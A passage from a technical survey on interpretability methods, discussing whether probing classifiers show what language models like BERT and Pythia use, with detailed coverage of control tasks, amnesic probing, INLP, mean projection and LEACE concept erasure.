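Real sentences can't settle whether a model encodes only what its task requires, so Ravichander and colleagues invented a task with exactly known requirements. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the hypothesis counts as entailed if both strings begin with the same letter. So "a" entails "ab" but not "ba". They then inserted the letter c into some strings, always after the first letter, so a model can solve the task perfectly by comparing first letters and ignoring c. Finally, they trained a probe to detect whether a string contained c.

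The task had four versions. These results are for a BiLSTM with 200 hidden units, which solved every version with 100% accuracy. A probe that always gave the more common answer would be right 50.2% of the time.

| Version | Strings that contain c | Probe's accuracy on c |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1 |
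| Full | Both strings, whenever the hypothesis is entailed | 100.0 |

In the "full" version, c reveals the answer, so a model could reasonably rely on it. In the "uncorrelated" version, c still reveals the premise's first letter. c is useless only in the "noise" version, and the probe still detected it there 90% of the time. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper, because there are no parser errors or pretrained embeddings to explain it.

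Ravichander and colleagues varied the encoder from 10 to 600 hidden units. Accuracy on the task stayed the same, but c was harder to decode from smaller encoders, and a larger probe didn't reliably make it easier. Current language models have representations with thousands of components, which might leave more room for information their task doesn't require, but that task is also far more demanding than comparing two letters.

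### Learned or left over?

Ravichander and colleagues say that models "learn to encode" such properties incidentally, but their experiments don't show that the encoding is learned. An LSTM feeds every letter into its running state, so c will leave a trace in the final vector unless the network learns to block it. An untrained encoder might have scored just as well, but they didn't test one on this task.

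Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made that comparison for image networks. One of their datasets shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance is 4.3%. Training the network to name the large letter made that letter easier to decode and the small letter harder, though the small letter stayed above chance. In this experiment, the information about the small letter, which the task didn't require, was left over from the random network, and training had removed some of it.

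Training can also make a useful property harder to decode. When colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, colour became almost perfectly decodable, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than in the untrained network. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that networks tend to favour the features they learn first, usually the simpler ones. A probe's score can therefore reflect how easy a property was to learn, so a low score doesn't show that the property was irrelevant to the task.

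Transformers, which Ravichander and colleagues left to future work, provide similar evidence. BERT's pretraining takes the place of the GloVe vectors in their encoders. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that training BERT further on MultiNLI lowered its scores on syntax probes by about as much as changing the random seed would. This was surprising, because models trained on MultiNLI often solve the task with shortcuts that don't involve syntax. The effect isn't always so small, but varies with the model, the new task and the property being probed, and is typically larger in higher layers, according to *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020).

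Li and Subramani followed two properties of words through the pretraining of larger language models by probing saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. A word's inflection was already highly decodable at the earliest checkpoints and became only slightly more so afterwards. Its base form was most decodable early on and tended to become less so as training continued.

Probing a model before training gives the clearest baseline. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on the untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that involve comparing numbers, probably because the probes had learned a value for each number from its token. The paper therefore doesn't treat high probe scores on these tasks in the trained model as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

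Randomising the whole network shows what training contributed overall, but not whether the contribution came from the embedding matrix or the layers above it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a fully random BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It recommends several baselines, including one that randomises only chosen blocks of the network, which can leave the embeddings unchanged. In a related test, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the embeddings and output layer in the same way with either pretrained or random transformer blocks, and counts a property as emerging from pretraining only if the pretrained blocks do better. Conditional probing, from Hewitt and colleagues, answers much the same question without randomising anything.

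### When the task is to predict all text

It is much harder to say which properties of a text a language model doesn't need. An NLI model makes one prediction per pair of sentences, but a language model predicts every token, and nearly any property helps to predict some of them, as tense does with the next verb. A control dataset for tense would have to be a corpus with no present-tense verbs, so the model's training data would lack half of the forms that the probe is meant to distinguish.

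Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask a narrower question. They call a feature useless at some point in a text if an ideal predictor of the very next token could do without it. Transformers learn many such features, and Rofin and colleagues trace them to the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training. For any layer and position, they prove that it splits into three parts:

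$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next token with the representation at that position. The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, which can use that representation through attention. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural in "keys" is little help in predicting "to" but is needed later to predict "are". The shared part comes from everything that doesn't pass through that representation. It still affects the representation because the model applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it isn't.

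Rofin and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes could still decode what was on those squares better than chance, though less well than on the squares that mattered. The direct part of the gradient had no detectable effect on how the model represented the irrelevant squares. The other two parts both helped the model represent them.

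The result was different for grammar. They trained tiny GPT-2-style models on children's stories and blocked the pre-cached part in some of them. Those models were much worse at predicting text, with a loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53 for the others. But probes for parts of speech and dependency labels did about equally well on both kinds of model, and most of the training signal for these features was direct. So language models probably learn basic grammar because it helps them predict the next word, not as an accident of training. This makes Ravichander and colleagues' result less worrying for grammar in language models than for tense in an NLI encoder. But it doesn't show that a model uses the grammar a probe finds when it produces a particular output.

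### What a probe can still establish

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use probes to identify the information a model relies on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the same position and recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses for causal tests. But Ravichander and colleagues consider probes useful when someone plans to reuse a model's representations for a new task. For example, a developer building a tense classifier on top of an NLI encoder only needs tense to be decodable, whether or not that information came from GloVe.

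They also think a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. Probes can decode even properties that are useless for the task, so a probe's success is weak evidence that the task requires a property. But if a model keeps its accuracy after a property is removed from its representations, it doesn't need that property. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model needed the property, because the edit may have removed something else that it needed.

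It is hard to know whether the property has disappeared. In the string task, Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress c by training the encoder against an adversary, a second classifier trained to detect c while the encoder was trained to prevent this. In the "noise" version, the adversary ended up doing no better than guessing. But a new probe trained on the same representations still detected c at least 94% of the time, more often than without suppression.

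A model may be able to perform a task even when several probes fail to decode the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models, adding a vector to each model's representations to make it perform the task. In five of the 72 task-model combinations, this worked 46% to 90% of the time, although no decoder tested, including a two-layer MLP probe, could recover the answer from the model's representations.

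## Does the model use what a probe finds?

If a model uses a property to make its predictions, deleting the property should make them worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a test in *Amnesic Probing*. Without changing BERT's weights, they removed a property such as part of speech from its representation of a word, passed the edited vector to the layer that predicts words, and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly. Researchers call this kind of edit concept removal.

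### Removing a property by projection

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had introduced mainly as a way to remove gender from word vectors. INLP starts from a set of labeled representations and works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project every representation onto the classifier's null space, which is the set of vectors that get a score of zero for every class.
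3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

If the classifier has a single direction $w$, the projection is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, suppose the representations have two components and the classifier labels a word a noun when $w \cdot h$ is positive, with $w = (3, 4)$. Then $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 25$. A noun at $(2, 1)$ has a score of $6 + 4 = 10$, so the projection subtracts $10/25 = 0.4$ times $w$ and moves the noun to $(0.8, -0.6)$. A verb at $(-1, -3)$ has a score of $-15$, so the projection adds $0.6$ times $w$ and moves the verb to the same point. Both words now have the same representation, with a score of zero, so no classifier of any kind could tell them apart.

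But a second verb, at $(-3, 1)$, moves to $(-2.4, 1.8)$. This is on the opposite side of the origin from the noun, so a new classifier can still separate the two. This is why INLP repeats the projection. A second round would remove the remaining difference, but in two dimensions it would also move every vector to $(0, 0)$, deleting all other information. BERT's representations have 768 components, so each round removes a much smaller share of the space, but it still removes some. Elazar and colleagues count one removed direction per class per round.

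INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. Running many rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well and disturbed other information less.

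### Two controls

Any large enough edit will harm a model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each experiment, removing the same number of random directions instead. If this did as much damage, they did not count the original result as evidence that the model uses what the probe found. This control matches the number of directions removed, but not how far the edit moves each vector.

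The other control gives the true labels back. Elazar and colleagues extended each edited representation with 32 learned numbers that identify the correct label, then retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the edit removed something else too. The control is easy to pass, because retraining might also help the output layer work around unrelated damage. A run that retrained the output layer without returning the labels would have measured this effect, but the published tables don't include one.

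### What BERT lost

BERT got 94% of words right when it was given the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict. The table shows the results of each edit to its final layer. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the top label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal | With labels returned |
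|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

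Removing dependency labels with INLP caused the largest drop in accuracy, 87 points, but only about 5 of those points can be credited to the labels in particular. INLP had removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost the same damage. Returning the labels restored accuracy to just 74%, so the edit had also destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this but still conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction. It may be, but this experiment is very weak evidence for it.

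The evidence on part of speech is much stronger. Removing the fine tags lowered accuracy by 44 points more than random removal did, and removing the coarse tags lowered it by 28 points more. For named entities the difference was 9 points. The loss of the labels explained most of this damage, though not all of it for the fine tags. Adding the fine tags back and retraining brought accuracy to 92.68%, about five points short of the 97% to 98% that adding labels and retraining gave with unedited representations.

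Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but unused at this point in the model. Probes identified them with about 84% accuracy, but removing that information from the model made word prediction very slightly better.

### When BERT has to guess the word

BERT mostly learns by filling in hidden words, so the easier task above isn't quite the one it was trained for. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with the target word masked. BERT got about 57% of words right. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy to 33%, compared with 55% for random removal. Removing named entities lowered it to 48%, compared with 57% for random removal. Removing phrase boundaries still lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. For dependency labels, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the representation has, so nothing was left to predict from and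 accuracy was 4.67% for both INLP and the random control.

Losing part of speech affected some words far more than others. These figures are for masked words of each kind:

| Kind of word | Before | After removing coarse part of speech | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 4.3 | 72.9 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 16.6 | 83.5 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 35.0 | 44.9 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 34.3 | 38.9 |

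In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, the edit changed BERT's predictions from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number for which BERT predicted a noun or verb rose from 200 before the edit to 3,982 after it. These errors are better evidence than the fall in overall accuracy, because one would expect them from a model that can no longer tell what part of speech belongs in the gap.

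### Removal from earlier layers

BERT might use a property only in layers before the final one. To test this, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from each layer in turn and ran the remaining layers on the edited representations.

When words were masked, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the last layers. When words were visible, probes decoded it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, where the damage reached 41 points. So removing a property does not reliably do the most damage at the layers where it is easiest to decode. This is a problem for studies that use probe scores to find where BERT processes each kind of grammar.

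Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers when the word was masked, though the effect was small. The first table shows only that the final prediction step doesn't need phrase boundaries, which isn't enough to conclude that BERT doesn't use them.

Later layers can also rebuild what INLP removes. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points. The property may have survived in a nonlinear form, or later layers may have recomputed it from the word itself, so a small effect on the output doesn't show that the model didn't use the property.

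### Does a higher probe score mean more importance?

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy "does not correlate with task importance". They give a Spearman correlation (a comparison of two rankings) of "8.5", evidently meaning 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871. But this comes from only six properties, and with so few points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a strong relationship.

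The result also depends on how one measures probe performance and a property's importance. The correlation is near zero when one ranks properties by raw probe accuracy and by the total fall in word accuracy, which puts dependency labels first. It rises to 0.58 if importance is instead the damage beyond the random control. It is 0.77 if importance is still the total fall but the probe's score is its margin over guessing the most common label. Neither of these higher correlations is significant, and two of the six properties are versions of part of speech, so one can conclude little in either direction.

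The narrower claim, that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information, needs only one good counterexample rather than a correlation. Phrase boundaries at the final layer are such a counterexample.

### What it takes to represent a property

When researchers say that a model represents part of speech, they usually mean more than that a probe can find it. The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a set of representations represents a property:

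- **Information:** the representations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a representation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough to show that a model carries information about a property. To show that the model uses that information, Harding requires an edit that makes every plausible probe's prediction of the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The edit must then make the model's output worse "in an expected way". The test covers every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers extract the property. An edit that disrupts one probe might leave the information in another form that the model can still use.

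Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If an edit meant to remove grammatical number from the model's representations changes both to 50%, that is evidence that the model used number. If the edit instead leads to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the prediction may be worse, but the model still favors the singular verb, so the edit must have changed something else, such as tense.

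By this standard, INLP is a rough test. It covers only linear probes, and it may damage other properties that share the same directions. Harding also considers it stronger than necessary, because it removes all the linear information when a modest increase in uncertainty would be enough. The standard requires an expected kind of error, and the changes from "and" to "rotate" fit that requirement much better than a fall in overall accuracy does.

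Harding cares about misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In a made-up example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by editing the representation so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the explanation. This kind of edit is a counterfactual intervention, which changes the value of a property instead of deleting it.

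Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already tried something similar on a two-layer LSTM. The network had to choose the verb form that agreed with a distant subject, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Probes for grammatical number on its upper layer were about 90% accurate on sentences where the network chose correctly, but only about 62% accurate where it chose wrongly. In the sentences it got wrong, number was already poorly encoded at the subject.

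Giulianelli and colleagues paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its activations until the probe's prediction was slightly closer to the correct number, and then ran it on the rest of the sentence. The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. In the example above, it gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the edit, and "suggests" a clearly higher probability afterwards. This shows that the network responds to number as the probe measures it. However, most of the network's errors remained, and the experiment didn't check whether the edit also changed other properties.

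Other philosophical work accepts much of Harding's account but drops the third criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls misrepresentation redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error doesn't belong in a test for representation. It also objects to Harding's task-relative definition of representation, but only as part of a general theory. The correcting experiment is useful either way, because it tests a specific explanation of a model's mistake.

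### Decodability and use in newer models

Studies of newer models have also found a gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few learned features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed the answer substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output instead. So part of what the probe reads affects the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone don't show which part.

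*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly found little overlap between the features behind a probe's score and those that drive the text a model generates. It suggests this may be a structural property of such models, but it tested only Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

The gap varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode a word's broader category. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, decoding the category and editing it to change the predicted word both worked relatively well. In Qwen3 14B, the category could often be decoded reasonably well, but the edits had little effect. Qwen3 might still use the category in a form that these edits didn't change.

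### Does decodability come before use in training?

A property might be decodable long before a model learns to use it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports such a delay in the Pythia models. But editing had a significant positive effect in only one of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and that effect was gone by the next checkpoint. The results therefore don't show the start of lasting use, which is needed to establish a delay.

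*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) provides better evidence, also from Pythia. Its prompts assign a different task to each of several names, add distracting text and then ask for one name's task. The model has to produce that task, and a probe has to predict it from the representation of the last token. With six names, guessing randomly among the six tasks would be right 16.7% of the time.

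In Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% at the first public checkpoint to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. A test that Ravulapalli and Chadha had specified in advance found no detectable difference in when the two accuracies began to rise. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so these data don't show when the information first became decodable.

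They then edited the representations on prompts that the model got wrong. Each edit used directions from the probe's weights to push the representation away from the model's answer by half the representation's length. The table shows how many of Pythia-1.4B's errors this fixed.

| Training step | Errors | Fixed by pushing towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | In a random direction |
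|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

Editing a layer's activations along the probe's directions, towards the correct answer, fixed 3% of the model's errors at step 1,000 and 80% at step 8,000. In another set of trials, the probe was right on about 23% of the model's errors at both checkpoints. This suggests that the probe's directions gained influence over the output without the answer becoming any easier to decode on those errors. But the edited layer differed between checkpoints, which could explain some of the change. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of errors fixed rose more gradually, from 13% to 46% and then 87%.

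Counting only repaired errors also misses any damage to answers that were already right. Over all prompts at step 8,000, pushing Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's answer slightly lowered its accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the last checkpoint, the same method raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that even this increase doesn't show that the unedited model uses the probe's directions. A strong push can make a model respond to a direction that normally has little effect on its answers.

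*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) matches learned features across checkpoints and estimates when each one becomes causally important for a task. In models trained on one language, it found a shift from features that detect particular tokens to features that detect grammatical patterns. With this method, researchers can date individual features instead of looking for one moment when the model starts using a whole property.

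At the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 95% of the prompts that the model got wrong. It is tempting to conclude that the model has the answer but loses it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a small example why this doesn't follow. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for the two answers be

$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

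The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on a representation that contains $Z$ would be right in every case the model gets wrong. So would a probe given only the two scores, because the second score reveals $Z$. The model therefore makes these errors because it gives the wrong answer the higher score, not because it has lost information about $Z$.

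To test whether the output step actually discarded the answer, they trained one probe on the final representation and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible tasks, then tested both on prompts with new wording. On the late checkpoint's errors, the representation probe was 14% accurate and the score probe was 18% accurate. Both did poorly, perhaps because they had only 20 training examples per task, and the comparison showed no sign of such a loss.

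## Can a property be removed or changed without damaging the rest?

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model used that property. The test underestimates the model's dependence on the property if the edit leaves some of it in a form that the model can still use, and overestimates it if the edit also damages something else the model needs. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method behind the original BERT results, can cause both errors at once.

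### When the probe relies on a correlated property

INLP deletes whatever directions its classifiers use. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier can use a property that only correlates with the target, even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. Most of their assumptions favour the probe. They assume that the two properties occupy separate components of the representation, and that the target's components are enough to label every training example correctly. Training maximises the margin, the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest examples. The classifier will still use the other property if that property also separates the labels among those nearest examples.

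Take a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Suppose the first component of its representation is positive for contradictions, and the second is positive when the sentence contains a negation word such as "never". A probe for negation has four training examples:

| Representation | Contradiction | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| (−1, 3) | no | yes |
| (−1, −1) | no | no |
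| (1, −3) | yes | no |

A probe that reads only the second component classifies all four examples correctly with a margin of 1, and a probe with the direction (1, 1) does so with a margin of 1.41. Training therefore favors the (1, 1) probe, although half of its weight is on the component for contradiction.

Removing the component along (1, 1) moves a contradiction with negation from (1, 3) to (−1, 1), and a contradiction without negation from (1, −3) to (2, −2). Before the edit, a classifier that used only the sign of the first coordinate labeled both correctly and ignored negation. After the edit, it mislabels the contradiction with negation, so its answer now depends on negation. A second round of INLP would move every vector to (0, 0), which would also remove all information about contradiction.

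Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round of INLP can mix the two properties like this and that later rounds can't undo the damage. Because real representations rarely meet the proof's assumptions, they also ran experiments with RoBERTa. Much as in Ravichander and colleagues' control datasets, they trained classifiers only on examples with a single value of the target property, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. Removing the property should then change nothing. But whenever the property correlated with the task's labels, INLP eventually reduced a contradiction classifier to chance accuracy and two tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy.

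On a synthetic dataset, accuracy fell to 50% even without a correlation between the two labels, though more slowly, so running many rounds of removal is harmful in itself. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one case where the labels agreed 80% of the time, Kumar and colleagues stopped when accuracy first dropped, but changing the supposedly removed property in the text still shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 points, more than it had before the removal.

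They conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the property. Elazar and colleagues required the edit to cause more damage than removing random directions, but removing a few random directions would seldom destroy the correlated property, so the targeted edit would still pass. Giving the true labels back is a better check, because knowing that a sentence contains "never" can't replace lost information about contradiction unless the two nearly always go together.

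### Making the class averages equal

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* recommends mean projection over INLP. Mean projection needs no classifier. It removes the direction $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference between the two classes' average representations. In the example above, the average is (0, 2) with negation and (0, −2) without it. The difference, (0, 4), lies exactly along the negation component, so removing that direction leaves the contradiction component unchanged. An average uses all the examples, not only those nearest the boundary as a margin does, but a few extreme vectors can distort it.

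In this example, mean projection removes no information about contradiction because contradictions make up half of each class. If most sentences with negation were contradictions, the class averages would also differ in the first component, and mean projection would remove some of that information.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows why it makes sense to work with averages. It proves that if all classes have the same average representation, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the representation and always gives the same answer. This is because a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average vector, so equal class averages give equal average scores. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, variation around that average score cannot lower the expected loss. The paper also proves the converse.

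Many edits make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, does so while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the representations, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the components vary together. Mean projection also moves every vector along $\delta$, but how far it moves each one depends only on the dot product of $h$ and $\delta$. LEACE accounts for correlations between components, so it can make a smaller edit.

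The guarantee covers only linear probes trained with convex losses, and it holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit. Suppose a representation has one component, with nouns at −2 and 2 and verbs at −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so no linear probe can get a lower cross-entropy than it would by always answering 50/50. But the rule "noun if above 1.5" gets three of the four right, because the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. A nonlinear probe can use the distance from 0 to get all four right. When mean projection was used to remove gender from GloVe vectors, a nonlinear classifier could still recover it with 81.6% accuracy. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can remove all nonlinear traces without other damage unless they know in detail how the data arose. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they might still use what LEACE leaves behind.

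Removing one property can also damage another that is correlated with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with chest X-rays. About 88% of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. An edit that removes all linear information about the tube has to make those two averages equal. After the edit, the score must either stop detecting collapsed lungs or have different averages for images with the same diagnosis, depending on whether they show a tube.

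He and colleagues prove that this choice is unavoidable when two such properties correlate. They tested vision models, but the algebra doesn't depend on what the vectors represent. A word's part of speech strongly predicts its dependency label, so an edit that removes every linear trace of dependency labels should either damage linear information about part of speech or leave dependency labels partly decodable among words with the same part of speech.

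### The BERT experiment repeated

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing experiment with all three methods. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly when it could see the word. Each random control removed as many directions as the edit above it.

| Edit | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
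|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random control | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random control | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random control | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for both dependency labels and fine part of speech, so these runs give no evidence that BERT uses either. In the original study, fine part of speech had been one of the best results, with 44 points more damage than the random control. INLP removed 585 directions in that study and 765 in this one, a difference that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the classifiers' starting weights. The conclusion about fine part of speech is weak because it depends on when INLP happens to stop.

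Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine part of speech and 12 for coarse part of speech. Removing that many random directions hardly affected BERT, and targeted removal did more damage in every case. So there is still evidence that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are far smaller than those first reported. Removing dependency labels originally lowered accuracy by 87 points, but with LEACE it lowered accuracy by only 7. The drop shrank from 82 points to 23 for fine part of speech and from 32 to 4 for coarse part of speech. For dependency labels, though, the gap between targeted and random removal hardly changed, going from about 5 points to about 7.

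Even the new figures do not show exactly how much each property contributes. Removing dependency labels or coarse part of speech with mean projection did about twice as much damage as removing them with LEACE, though after either method linear probes did little or no better than guessing the most common label. Mean projection may have damaged information other than the target property, and LEACE may have left nonlinear traces of the property that BERT could use. The results also come from a single run, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to retest named entities and phrase boundaries.

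When the word was masked, BERT guessed it correctly 57% of the time without an edit. Accuracy fell to 48% when LEACE removed dependency labels, 38% when it removed fine part of speech and 50% when it removed coarse part of speech, but stayed near 57% with each random control. Removing fine part of speech therefore eliminated about a third of BERT's correct guesses, a larger share than when BERT could see the word.

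A less precise edit can also be misleading about which layer relies on a property most. Belrose and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6.

They also applied LEACE to every layer in turn in the LLaMA and Pythia models, which they call concept scrubbing. The aim was to stop later layers from using linear information about part of speech that an edit to a single layer would miss. These are losses in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

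| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.57 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. The comparison with random directions is evidence that the models rely on it to some extent, but the Pythia 6.9B figure can't show how much. After scrubbing, that model predicted text worse than a method that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better, so the edits probably also pushed the representations into a range that the later layers couldn't handle.

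### Two encodings of one property

An edit can also fail because it targets directions that the model doesn't use. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, started with a task that no model can solve without using grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT should give a higher probability to "goes" than to "go", because the subject, "boy", is singular. BERT does this well, so it must use number in some form, which the experiment tried to identify.

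Lasri and colleagues ran INLP separately on nouns and verbs to find the directions that encode number in each. Removing the nouns' directions from the subject harmed agreement, but removing the verbs' directions from the subject did not. Removing the nouns' directions at the position of the masked verb did not harm agreement either. So BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. The mismatched removals also control for collateral damage, because they show that a similar edit does little harm when it removes the wrong directions.

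A probe trained on nouns and verbs together decoded grammatical number almost perfectly, but removing its directions at the position of the masked verb had little effect. If the researchers had trained only that probe and edited only that position, they could easily have concluded that BERT doesn't use number there.

The layers where the edits did harm show roughly where information about grammatical number moves from the subject to the verb. Edits to the subject stopped having an effect after layer 8, while edits at the verb's position had an effect only in the last few layers. Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject and by up to 40 points when no token could, so a large part of the information reaches the verb through other words.

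### Changing a value instead of deleting it

A counterfactual intervention, which changes a property's value, allows a more specific prediction than removal does. If the model uses the property, its output should change to fit the new value, which random damage would rarely cause.

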